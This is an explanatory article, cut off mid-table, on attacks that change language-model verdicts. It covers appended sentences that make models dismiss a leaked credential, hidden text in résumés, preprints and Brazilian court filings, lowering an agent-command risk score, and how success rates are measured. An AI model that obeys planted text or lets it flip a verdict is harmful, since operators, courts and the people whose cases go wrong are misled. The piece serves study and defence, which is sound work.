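# Manipulating language-model verdicts through adversarial content in documents

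## Models that judge documents written by interested parties

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Companies also use these models to judge documents. For example, a model reads a customer's complaint and picks the department that will handle it, or reads a contract clause and marks it as routine or as one for a lawyer. A verdict here means any label, choice, score or yes/no answer that a model gives based on a document and that people or software then act on.

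In many of these uses, the evidence comes from someone who gains from a particular verdict. For example, customers write their own complaints, and the other side's lawyers draft contract clauses. Such a person can add or change text so that the model returns the verdict they want even when the facts support a different one. Much of the research measuring this dates from autumn 2026, when several companies began to offer models that return only verdicts.

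### How a model reaches a verdict

The operator (the organisation that runs the system) supplies a question and an answer menu, the finite set of permitted answers. The model receives these along with the evidence. *Measure, Don't Guess*, a blog post from the data company Snowflake, gives a simple example. The evidence is a complaint about a financial firm, the question is which product the complaint concerns, and the model returns one answer from a menu of seven, which includes mortgage, debt collection and student loan.

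Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, a preprint from the security company Enkrypt AI, write the arrangement as a function:

$$f(x, q, A) = (\hat{a}, p)$$

Here $x$ is the evidence, $q$ the question and $A$ the menu of options. The output is an answer $\hat{a}$ from $A$ and a probability distribution $p$ over $A$. Some systems return only the answer.

In *Evaluating decision models for document categorization*, the consultancy Thoughtworks asked Laya, a small model that anyone can download, to assign a legal document to one of four subject areas. Laya gave "legal" a probability of 0.826, "finance" 0.122, "technology" 0.032 and "medical" 0.021, so it returned "legal". Thoughtworks also tested it on cooking recipes and a poem, which fit none of the four areas. No area reached the minimum probability that Thoughtworks had set, so these documents remained uncategorised.

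That minimum, called a confidence threshold, is the reported probability above which the operator accepts a verdict without human review. The threshold is why many operators want probabilities, because it lets software settle most cases and leaves only the doubtful ones for a person.

For a yes/no question, the model returns the probability of "yes", and the application usually treats anything above 0.5 as a yes. For a rating on a scale with $K$ levels, the model returns a number from 0 to $K-1$, and the nearest level counts as the verdict. An attacker who moves a rating from 1.0 to 1.4 therefore leaves the verdict at level 1, while moving it from 1.4 to 1.6 changes the verdict to level 2.

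Researchers count a verdict as correct when it matches a reference label that came with the data, but these labels can be wrong. Snowflake took its labels from the categories that a US consumer agency had recorded, and notes that it measured agreement with those categories without checking that they were right.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its whole input, including the operator's question, the answer options and the evidence, as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When Birur and colleagues used a chat model as a judge, for instance, they sent it a single message containing the record, the options as a lettered list and an instruction to answer with one letter. Developers can mark where the evidence begins and ends, and training can make a model favour the operator's instructions over any that appear elsewhere. But the markers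 are tokens too, and the learned preference doesn't always hold. An ordinary language model has no equivalent of the strict separation that a database can keep between a command and the values it works on.

A model can therefore follow text in the evidence that is written as an instruction. Deliberately placing such text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction is called prompt injection. A crude example would be a line at the end of a complaint instructing the model to pick the refunds department.

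Prompt injection is only part of the subject, though. A model that judges a document has to let the document influence its answer. Even if an operator trained a model to disregard every command in a complaint, the model would still have to weigh the complaint's claims, which could include false statements or slanted arguments. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this, in which comments from outsiders can persuade a model to reach a wrong verdict without giving any instructions or adding any facts.

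### Wrong answers and hijacked agents

Discussions of prompt injection often centre on agents, which are models that can use tools to send e-mail, run code or buy things. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or message, and the agent that reads it does something its user never asked for, such as forwarding private mail to a stranger. A defender can look for actions that have no place in the task, and the operator can also withhold the tool needed to carry them out.

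When an attack changes a verdict, the model still takes in a record and returns a permitted answer, as the operator intended. The answer is wrong, but somebody has to read the record to see that. The harm comes from what happens as a result of the answer. Birur and colleagues list consequences for each of the fields they tested: a complaint stalls in a queue, a restrictive clause never reaches the company's lawyers, and a critical software vulnerability is recorded as routine.

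The two kinds of attack overlap when a verdict decides what an agent may do. Wang and colleagues list this among the typical uses. An engineer at Datadog, a monitoring software company, says in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) that his team already has a model score the risk of commands that agents generate. An attacker who can lower that score can get a dangerous command past the check without taking control of the scoring model.

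### Three kinds of system

The simplest way to get a verdict is to ask a chat model for a label in ordinary words. The model replies in free text, and the operator's software has to find the label in it. Thoughtworks notes that the software must also handle malformed replies and answers that weren't among the options. Wang and colleagues note that a free-text reply can also carry an attacker's instructions to the next program in the chain, which may be another language model.

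A developer can instead require the chat model to follow a schema, a formal description of the fields a reply must have and the values each field may take. Output in a fixed form like this is called structured output. In one common method, software blocks any token that would break the schema as the model writes, so a finished reply always fits. The model is still a chat model that writes one token at a time, and the schema may allow free text, such as in a field for reasons.

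The third kind is the decision model, a model or interface that returns only a choice, a score or a probability. Two commercial products matter most for the research.

Jev is the first model from TypeSafe AI, which the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida founded with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng (Kumari, 2026, *What is Jev?*). Almeida (2026) announced it on 14 September in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. He grants that ordinary language models can also return "type-safe structured values", but objects that software must still parse and validate their output, and that they are slow and expensive. By his figures, Jev answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds and costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

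A developer who uses Jev sends it a state and one or more typed questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the opening page of its documentation, defines the state as the evidence and any other data on the case. The model evaluates all the questions in parallel, each in isolation. TypeSafe recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and tells developers to split anything that needs longer reasoning into parts and combine the answers in their own code. It therefore calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgment. Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* interprets this more narrowly to mean that a model that writes no text cannot make up statements, though it can still misclassify a document, and adversarial attacks can still succeed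 against it.

The other product is OpenAI's Decisions API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another. OpenAI's developer guide, *Decisions*, says the API can be used to "check conditions, select from fixed options, and score text and images against a rubric". One request can hold up to 400 questions about the same material. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says that it runs on the company's model GPT-6 Luna, focused on "questions with bounded answers". Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) reports that the limited preview began on 29 September and the public beta on 6 October. The API became generally available on 22 October 2026.

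The two companies offer the same types of question under slightly different names.

| What the operator wants to know | TypeSafe's name | OpenAI's name | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this true of the case? | Noul | predicate | a probability from 0 to 1 |
| Which of these options fits? | Choice | choice | one option from the menu |
| Where on this scale does it fall? | Score | score | a rating on an ordered scale |

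TypeSafe built Jev without the ability to generate text. GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, is a general model that customers can also reach through OpenAI's ordinary chat interface, so researchers can submit the same case through both interfaces and compare the results, as Birur and colleagues did. Their only evidence that both interfaces use the same model is that both return the same model name.

Cloudflare and Perplexity also sell decision models, and others are free to download. Research has concentrated on Jev, which came first and sold well. Mynavi News reports that in the week to 21 October, two versions of Jev received the most requests of any decision models on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. Results on Jev may not apply to its competitors, and the measurements in later sections differ considerably between models.

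### What the attacker can and cannot do

Birur and colleagues give their attacker only the powers that the subject of a decision would have in practice. A record usually has several fields, and the attacker writes one of them: the complaint they filed, the clause they drafted, the code change they submitted. Within that field they add text after what is already there. This is the attacker-controlled text, and every other byte of the record stays as it was. The question and the menu are out of reach, and so is the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. (Other researchers have studied attackers who rename the options on the menu. That takes access to the operator's side, and a complainant has none.)

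The attacker sees at most the model's answer and its probabilities, and chooses in advance which wrong answer to aim for. Each query to the model costs money, so how practical an attack is depends partly on how many queries it needs.

Wang and colleagues describe a somewhat different attacker, who writes up to ten comments of at most 400 characters each beneath a record the attacker cannot edit, as a customer might reply to a support ticket. The application labels every comment as external. This attacker knows the correct verdict and will accept any other. Both goals occur in practice. Someone who wants a restrictive clause to pass as one particular harmless type needs that exact verdict, while someone who wants to keep a complaint away from the fraud team will accept any other queue.

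One of these assumptions favors the attacker, because a person who files a complaint with a bank does not normally see the probabilities that the bank's model returns. To get them, they would have to buy access to the same model, guess or find out the bank's question and list of possible answers, and test drafts on their own account. Anyone can buy access if the model is sold publicly. The question and answers are easier to work out for a standard task than for one the bank designed itself, and published success rates are mostly measured with the attacker already knowing them.

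The attack is also limited because the text that Birur and colleagues add often names the desired answer outright, and a person who opened the record would notice it. They state that the danger concerns verdicts that nobody reviews.

### A leaked key that passes for a test value

One case from *JevBreak* serves as the example throughout. Programmers sometimes leave passwords or access keys in source code by mistake, and programs called secret scanners search for them. Many of the findings are harmless, because manuals and tests contain many dummy keys. An operator can have a model sort the findings. The model receives as evidence a code excerpt with the suspicious value marked, and it chooses from a menu that includes one answer for a real credential and another for "placeholder or test".

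Birur and colleagues took a finding from Decision Bench, an open collection of such tasks with reference answers. The finding came from a public code repository, and its reference answer was that the credential is real. They then searched for a sentence that would make a model answer "placeholder or test" when added after the code, with the code and the flagged value unchanged. They found a different sentence for each of the seven models in their study, always in fewer than twenty queries. A flip is a change like this, from a correct verdict to a wrong one after somebody has added text.

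Version 1.13 of Jev gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.84, and version 1.14 gave it 0.80. If software acts on that verdict, it closes the alert and the key keeps working. That might suit a contributor who wants the alert closed, but it would be more useful to someone who has already copied the key.

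## Hidden text found in résumés, research papers and court filings

Researchers wrote the sentences that made models dismiss a leaked key and used them only in tests. Job applicants, scientists and lawyers have tried cruder methods on real systems. Most known cases involve text, usually in a PDF, that software reads but people can't see. There is good evidence that people do this and almost none that it has ever changed a real decision, though experiments with the same technique show that it could.

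### What the page shows and what the software reads

A PDF usually stores a page of text as instructions for drawing characters in a given position, font, size and colour. A viewer follows these instructions to display the page. Software that prepares a PDF for a language model often extracts the characters without drawing the page, so it also picks up white text on a white background, which a person reading the page wouldn't see.

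*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to hide text in a résumé. An applicant can match the text to the background colour, shrink it to one point or less, place it off the page or behind another element, or put it in a layer that PDF viewers don't display. All four can be done with an ordinary PDF editor.

*MALDOC*, by Shekhar, Bordoloi and colleagues, describes a testing platform that alters PDFs by inserting hidden text, laying new content over old, or tampering with a font so that the page displays one character while the software reads another. A person signing a contract could then see one sum while the model checking it reads a different one. This attacker has more freedom than the complainant who controls one field of a record, because whoever submits a PDF supplies the whole file.

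Shekhar and colleagues took PDFs from a public collection that comes with questions and reference answers. They gave the original and altered versions to simulated agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Grok. They scored the answers with F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The answers scored 79 to 97 on the originals and 6 to 11 on the altered files, with little difference between the three methods. People who compared 30 pairs of pages saw no difference in 97% of them. PhantomLint, a program for finding hidden prompts, flagged 28% of the files with hidden text, 15% of those with overlays and 10% of those with altered fonts.

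The overall success rate of 86% is a looser measure, because Shekhar and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent calls the wrong tool, records a wrong value, performs its task worse or merely uses more tokens. Their abstract also reports "72% task degradation", but in the body of the paper 72% is the share of successful attacks that made task performance worse, or about 62% of all runs. It isn't clear how that fits with the near-total collapse in F1. Many of the alterations change facts rather than give commands, so a model that repeats an altered figure has read the file correctly. The results are good evidence that these models act on extracted text that no reader can see, but weaker evidence of how often a verdict would change.

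### Résumés

Zhang and colleagues presented the largest field study at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in August 2026. They examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ, with names and contact details removed. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019. HireEZ took part in the research and now uses the detectors in its products.

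The main detector first uses fixed rules to find text smaller than about 4 points, text in nearly the same colour as its background, and text that is almost invisible when the page is rendered. About 98% of résumés pass this stage. For the rest, GPT-5 receives only the suspicious fragments and classifies each as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. Checking a résumé costs about a hundredth of a cent.

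The team compared this detector with a second one, in which a model that can read images looks for extracted text that is missing from the visible page. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that 86.1% of the main detector's hits were real, and they found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged.

The main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound because the detector may miss some cases. But some flags are false alarms, and removing them at the measured rate leaves about 1,750 résumés, or 0.9%. However, a clean sample of 100 is too small to rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would mean more hidden text than the detector found. One per cent is therefore a fair figure for what this method catches, but the true share could be well above it.

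In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an article from Duke University, Kingery (2026) writes that the numbers for hidden text in résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. That can only refer to the number of résumés. The platform was receiving far more of them, while the share with hidden text in the matching product fell over the same months from around 1.5% to around 1.0%. In the tracking systems, the share was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, reached about 1.2% in 2024 and was back at 0.67% in late 2025.

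Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden data, not commands. The data was mostly lists of skills, but also included invented experience, certificates and requirements copied from job advertisements. Zhang and colleagues call this prompt injection too, but their percentages imply that roughly 140 of nearly 200,000 résumés contained hidden commands. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening, so at least the older cases targeted ordinary keyword search. Zhang and colleagues suspect that hidden qualifications work better than commands because many systems sort a résumé into fields before scoring it, but they didn't test this.

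Most applicants who used commands combined several known tricks, and a few hid a false statement that the application had already passed. None used the strange-looking strings that researchers generate by computer to exploit a particular model.

Two existing detectors that look for the wording of instructions, PromptGuard and PromptArmor, caught 5% and 7% of the résumés with hidden text in a test set of 10,000. Some hidden text, such as a list of programming languages, contains no instructions and can be identified only by checking whether it is visible.

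None of this shows that hidden text gets anyone hired. The résumé data didn't include hiring decisions, and the team chose not to try the attacks on live systems. The applicants' intent is also uncertain, since Kingery reports a co-author's remark that some may have used templates without knowing what was hidden in them. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) mentions an applicant who wrote that he had got an interview within a day of using hidden prompts. The blogger doesn't claim to know whether the prompts helped.

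Controlled experiments suggest a limited effect. *ResumeShield* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes tests in which inserted self-promotion raised a résumé's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed when many candidates did the same.

### Research papers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. In the other three, the hidden text specified the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial faults to mention.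 Many of the hidden texts were nearly identical, so Lin suspects that authors copied them from one another.

Lin describes his count of 18 as a lower bound that can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. His search could find only familiar wording in public files, so it would miss hidden text that an author put in the version sent to a conference and removed before posting the paper.

The Decoder reports that a professor at KAIST in South Korea called hiding text in papers unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of a paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI. Defenders, including some authors, argue that the hidden text is a trap that exposes reviewers who give manuscripts to a chatbot, which many journals and conferences forbid.

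Lin replies that a real trap would give the author no advantage. It might instruct the model to review a different paper, which an editor would notice at once. The 18 manuscripts all asked for praise, and a reviewer who fell for one would submit a favourable review that looked like any other. Conference organisers have since set traps closer to the kind Lin describes. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the organisers of NeurIPS 2026, a large AI conference, hid in submitted papers instructions that make a model use telltale phrases.

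It is doubtful that the prompts hidden in research papers would have worked. Collu and colleagues (2025) tested one of them in *Publish to Perish*. The model ignored the instruction not to mention weaknesses, and its review was very positive both with and without the hidden text. In Lin's test, hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer had explicitly asked for criticism.

Hidden text works much better when it is well designed. In the preprint *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 100 papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, all of which had appeared before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They wrote some instructions as internal notes that suited the document and others as system settings with priority levels. They then uploaded the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini through the normal web pages, as a reviewer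 in a hurry might, and ran 5,600 trials. ChatGPT followed the hidden text in 78% of trials and Gemini in 86%.

Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, breaks the results down by what the text asked for.

| Hidden instruction | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Write an enthusiastic review | 92.88% | 85.63% |
| Write a harsh review | 52.75% | 79% |
| Refuse to write a review | 80.25% | 89.75% |
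| Insert a disguised marker phrase | 90.25% | 88.75% |

Text at the beginning of a paper worked better than text at the end, by about 14 percentage points for ChatGPT and 10 for Gemini.

The enthusiastic reviews are the hardest to interpret. Torrielli compares their tone with that of human reviews of the same papers, but a better comparison would be with reviews the same chatbots write when the papers contain no hidden text. Collu and colleagues saw that chatbots tend to be generous anyway, so the hidden text may not explain all of that 93%. This doubt applies much less to the harsh reviews and hardly at all to the refusals and marker phrases, which a chatbot would rarely produce without hidden instructions.

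Two medical studies measured changes in the model's recommendation, which is closer to a verdict. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* reports that hidden text changed the recommendation in 608 of 720 simulated reviews (84.4%). The rate ranged from 57.2% for Claude to 100% for DeepSeek. A warning in the reviewer's prompt lowered the overall rate only to 76.8%.

The second study, *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, used four versions of one urology paper, three of which contained a deliberate flaw. The researchers ran every condition 30 times on three small models that are now old: Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. According to a summary of the results, *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026), in some conditions the models went from never recommending acceptance to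 nearly always recommending it, and they became worse at spotting the flaws.

By late 2026, hidden prompts had also reached a journal. Taylor & Francis retracted a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* after its authors confirmed that they had put a concealed prompt into a revised version. According to Tomorrow's Publisher, they used white one-point type in the data availability statement to ask for praise, no criticism and acceptance. Their admission shows that they tried to influence a model's review, but not that a reviewer gave the manuscript to a model or that the paper would have failed without the prompt.

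Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) describes a second case. Nick Brown, who investigates faulty research, searched the PDF of a preprint for the word "Ignore" and found an instruction inside a figure, in tiny letters of exactly the same colour as the graph. The journal version doesn't contain the text. The preprint was on SSRN, a server that Lin had searched the year before and found nothing.

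### Court filings

Brazilian courts use AI tools to organise filings and help judges prepare drafts, and in 2026 they began to punish lawyers for hidden instructions. In May a labour judge in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers whose petition contained white text on a white background that instructed an AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that the court's AI assistant, Galileu, had flagged the text. The fine was 10% of the value of the claim, about 84,000 reais according to Jornal do Tocantins' *Comando oculto*.

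The judge took the text as an attempt to manipulate the court's system, but its wording suggests that it may have been aimed at the opposing side, whose job is to contest the petition. Estado de Minas' *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026) points out that the instruction could have affected the defendant's AI tool as well as the court's. The lawyers denied any manipulation and claimed that they wanted to protect their client from improper use of AI, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*. The bar association suspended both lawyers but lifted one suspension when a technical check did not confirm that the lawyer had touched the electronic file.

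The hidden text did not affect the result. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the plaintiff won by default because the defendant never responded. The judge noted that the attempt had done no concrete harm to the proceedings and said the fine was meant as a deterrent.

Other Brazilian courts followed. The first five rows below come from Estado de Minas, whose article also promotes a company's detection tool. Details of the October case come from Centrum.cz and *How AI Manipulations Could Reshape Legal Advocacy* (Charlotin, 2026).

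| Court | What the hidden text called for | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Labour court, São Paulo | a draft judgment rejecting the claim | fine of ten minimum wages for two lawyers |
| Superior Court of Justice, Sixth Panel, September | a reading in favour of the defence | referral to the bar and federal prosecutors |
| Superior Court of Justice, Second Panel, September | not reported | fine for a municipality of 10% of the case's value |
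| Supreme Federal Court, Justice Zanin | success for the appeal | fine of two minimum wages and a referral |
| Supreme Federal Court, Justice Moraes | refusal of all commands to GPT | fine of 5,000 reais and a referral |
| Superior Court of Justice, 20 October | a more favourable assessment of the appeal | fine of 20,000 reais for three lawyers and a referral |

In the October case, the court stressed that a failed attempt is not automatically less serious. All the reported attempts were caught, so a hidden instruction that worked unnoticed would not be among them. The cases therefore don't show how often the courts' tools follow such text.

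A case in the United States is less well documented. Centrum.cz, citing CNN Brasil, writes that Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. of Connecticut referred to the Parauapebas ruling when dealing with hidden text in a filing. Tom's Hardware describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid a long prompt in a filing, which was discovered when a clerk noticed odd spacing. The court treated the plaintiff leniently but now requires printed documents. Tom's Hardware names neither the plaintiff nor the court, so this may or may not be the Connecticut case.

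### Manipulation that nobody hides

An operator can remove most hidden text by giving the model only what a person would see on the page, but this does not remove false claims in the visible text. An applicant who lists the same false skills in visible text passes every check that compares the page with the extracted characters, because the two match.

Many records have nowhere to hide text. Source code is plain text without colours or font sizes, and the sentences that changed the verdict on the leaked key were visible below the code. The outside comments that Wang and colleagues tested were visible too. Hiding text is useful when a person will look at the document as well as a model, as with a job application or a scientific paper. An attacker gains little from hiding text when software closes thousands of alerts that nobody opens.

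Hidden text is also overrepresented among the known cases because it is easier to find. Lin and Brown searched for stock phrases that don't belong in a scientific paper, Zhang and colleagues looked for characters that don't show on the page, and Galileu detected white text. None of these searches would catch a false claim in ordinary type, so the counts don't show how common visible manipulation is.

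Concealment also makes it easier to judge whether a document is manipulative. The judge in Parauapebas didn't have to decide whether the petition argued fairly, because an honest filing has no need for hidden instructions to an AI system. Visible sentences that present the facts in the writer's favour are much harder to condemn, because complaints, résumés and legal briefs consist largely of them.

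## When a changed verdict counts as a manipulated one

A verdict that changes after somebody adds text to a record isn't necessarily wrong. If a customer complains about a missing refund and then adds that the bank has paid it, the complaint may well belong in another queue. A researcher who only counted changed verdicts would record this as a successful attack. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with *JevAdvBench*, a set of adversarial tests for decision models. They threw out 2,216 of the 7,802 altered test questions they generated, mostly because the alteration seemed to have changed the right answer.

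### A definition based on who supplied the facts

Wang and colleagues treat a correct verdict as the result of applying a rule to facts:

$$D^* = R(F)$$

Here $D^*$ is the correct verdict. The rule $R$ consists of the permitted answers and the criterion, which is the question's test or threshold. The facts $F$ come from the record and from sources that the operator has authorised to change them, such as a designated reviewer. A new fact is any claim about the case that the record neither states nor strictly entails.

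Under one definition, a change of verdict is legitimate only if an authorised source caused it by changing the facts. Every other change is a manipulation, even if the text that caused it is true.

They use this to argue that a model makes an error whenever comments without new facts change its correct verdict. The argument has four premises:

1. The rule is fixed, because the commenter can't edit the question or the answers.
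2. The facts are fixed, because the comments add none and the commenter has no authority to change any.
3. The model's first verdict was correct.
4. Equivalent descriptions of a case should lead to the same choice.

Decision theorists call the last premise invariance. A patient who accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate should also accept it if the surgeon instead describes the risk as a 10% death rate.

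If only one answer can be correct, the first three premises already show that the new verdict is wrong. Invariance adds that the model had no good reason to change its verdict. The argument is useful to researchers because they only have to check that the first verdict was correct and that the comments added no facts, rather than judge the new verdict on its merits.

### Four comments on a leaked key

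Four invented comments on the leaked key show where the premises hold. In each case, a model first classifies the key as a real credential, then switches to "placeholder or test" after an outsider comments.

Suppose the outsider correctly writes that the value is the sample key from a supplier's manual. The record doesn't mention a manual, so the comment adds a fact and the argument doesn't apply. Under the definition, the change still counts as a manipulation because the commenter wasn't authorised, even though the new verdict is true. "Correct" therefore means correct according to the record and the authorised sources, both of which may be incomplete.

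Now suppose that someone who has copied the key writes the same sentence, and it is false. The model receives the same text, so it cannot tell the honest commenter from the thief. This is the best reason for judging a change by its source. Under that rule, however, honest information has no effect until an authorised person confirms it.

In the third case, the model's first verdict was a mistake. The model overlooked that the file name in the excerpt identifies the file as test data, and the outsider points this out. The rule and the facts are unchanged, but the premise that the first verdict was correct is false. Under the definition, the correction is still a manipulation. Wang and colleagues accept this consequence. Their proposed defence would block the change, and they recommend sending such comments through an authorised reviewer.

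They also appeal to game theory, where a rational listener ignores unverifiable claims from someone whose interests are sufficiently opposed to the listener's. But anyone can verify a remark about a file name by looking at the name. The definition makes sense as a rule about who may change a verdict, but it is less convincing as an account of what manipulation is, because it counts a helpful correction as manipulation as well as a lie.

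Researchers avoid the third case by attacking only records that the model first judged correctly, which works only if the reference labels are right. For 586 of their 862 questions, Hu and colleagues used as the label the answer that Jev itself gave consistently over ten runs. Three language-model agents that could not see these labels agreed with nearly all of them, and Hu and colleagues corrected five of the seven that the agents disputed. Any mistake that Jev and the agents share would remain in the labels, and an attack that corrected Jev's answer would count as a success.

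The fourth comment is about what the question means. Suppose the record states that the key expired last year, and the outsider argues that a key that no longer works isn't a real credential. The comment adds no facts, but "real" could mean either that the supplier once issued the key or that it still opens something. Unless the operator has said which, the rule doesn't determine a single correct verdict, so it is unclear whether the first verdict was correct.

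### Whether a new reading changes the question

One objection to the whole argument is that if a comment persuades the model to apply a different criterion, the commenter has in effect edited the question, so the rule wasn't fixed. Wang and colleagues' attack, LEVER, discards comments that rewrite the question or claim that it has changed, but allows comments on how to interpret the existing words.

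They reply that readers who disagree can disregard comments that reinterpret the criterion, because the attack also works without them. On 58 records, LEVER changed 20 verdicts with all four types of argument and 15 without reinterpretation. With so few records, the difference could be due to chance.

The reply shows that the result doesn't depend entirely on reinterpretation, but doesn't quite settle the objection. Another of the four types lets the writer propose a condition or an exception, which can also alter how the rule applies. And when an authorised source reinterprets the criterion, the proposed defence treats this as a change of rule and passes the case to a person. Wang and colleagues consistently hold that a new interpretation should never change a verdict by itself, but they are less consistent about whether it changes the rule.

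### Checking the answer instead of the facts

Other researchers allow new facts as long as the right answer stays the same. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested sentences that supply natural-sounding background. Such a sentence may state something new, but it must not make another answer correct or cast doubt on the original one. Three annotators judged 250 of the successful additions, and in 91.6% of cases a majority found that the text read naturally, left the right answer unchanged and contained no decisive new evidence. Wang and colleagues dispute how many of these successes are real errors, because most of the successes they obtained with the same method added facts.

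People find it much easier to agree on whether a text adds a fact than on whether it changes the right answer. Wang and colleagues had two graduate students judge 90 successful attacks, 30 from each of three methods. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for whether the text added a new fact. For whether it would change the correct verdict, kappa was 0.08, and clearer instructions raised it only to 0.14. (Kappa can also be low when nearly all cases get the same answer, so these figures don't prove that the students often disagreed.)

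Hu and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used language models as reviewers. On 52 altered questions, their first review agreed with another model's judgments at a kappa of only 0.14, and their stricter review at 0.41. Asking about the right answer is closer to what an operator wants to know, but the results depend more on who checks.

Both approaches are meant to exclude decisive lies. An applicant who falsely claims to hold a required licence, for example, adds a new fact that would change the right answer if it were true. An operator would regard the resulting verdict as a successful deception, but a strict reviewer would reject the text under either approach. The rates these researchers report after checking are therefore weak evidence of how often a plain lie works.

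### The measures of success

An invented example shows how the common measures differ. A model judges 10 records and gets 8 right. Each record has three possible wrong answers, and an attacker tries to force each one separately on each of the 8 correct records. The attacker can force all three on 2 records, two on 3 records, and none on the other 3.

| Measure | What counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
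| Any flip | records on which the attacker can force at least one wrong answer | initially correct records | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Targeted success | attempts that produce exactly the wrong answer chosen beforehand | all pairs of an initially correct record and a wrong answer | 12/24 = 50% |
| Full control | records on which the attacker can force every wrong answer | initially correct records | 2/8 = 25% |
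| Accuracy under attack | initially correct records on which the attacker can force no wrong answer | all records | 3/10 = 30% |

The 12 targeted successes occurred on 5 records, with three on each of 2 records and two on each of the other 3. Without any attack, the model got 2 records wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy under attack is the only measure here that includes those 2 records.

Real results vary in the same way. Birur and colleagues attacked version 1.14 of Jev and report 31.6% targeted success, 20.2% full control and 39.6% accuracy under attack. That accuracy means 95 of the 240 records withstood every attempt. Since Jev had judged 238 correctly at first, the attackers could force at least one wrong answer on 143 of them, or about 60%. The success rate of the same experiment is therefore about 60%, 32% or 20%, depending on the definition of success.

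Full control also takes more successes when more answers are permitted. An attacker needs one success when there are two permitted answers and eight separate successes when there are nine. Attackers gained full control of Jev 1.14 on 21 of 44 records with two wrong answers, but on only 2 of 105 with five or more. For GPT-6 Luna, they gained it on 66 of 103 records with five or more wrong answers. Records with more options count for more in targeted success, because a record with nine options contributes eight attempts and a yes/no record only one.

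Some researchers also require a minimum size of change. Wang and colleagues call every change to a wrong verdict "any flip", but their main measure is the margin flip, which excludes results close to the boundary. For a yes/no question, the probability must pass 0.5 by at least 0.1. For a choice, the leading wrong answer must be at least 0.1 ahead of the correct one. On a five-level rating scale, the score must land at least 0.4 outside the range that rounds to the correct level. LEVER achieved any flip on 44.9% of Jev's correct verdicts and a margin flip on 34.7%. For ratings of film reviews, the gap was much wider, with rates of 43.1% and 19.0%.

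Wang and colleagues also measure "effective success", which counts a changed verdict only if the added text passes an independent check. A language model that took no part in the attack screens the text for new facts, contradictions of the record, changes to the question, commands and claims of authority. Applying this check lowered LEVER's margin flips from 75 to 65 of 216 records.

The success rate also depends on how researchers treat cases that fail a check. Suppose that on one of the 5 vulnerable records in the invented example, the only texts that worked contained a new fact. If the researcher counts that record as a failed attack, the rate of any flip becomes 4/8, or 50%. If the researcher removes the record, the rate is 4/7, or 57%. Hu and colleagues report a success rate on Jev of 55.1% before their review, 46.3% when they remove the rejected texts, and 32.3% when they count those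 texts as failures.

### Why rates from different papers can't be ranked

Four groups attacked version 1.13 of Jev and published these overall rates:

| Study | What the attacker may add or change | Wrong answer sought | Query limit | Out of | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birur and colleagues | text at the end of one field, including commands and claims of authority | each wrong answer in turn | 256 per record and answer | 983 pairs of record and answer | 36.6% |
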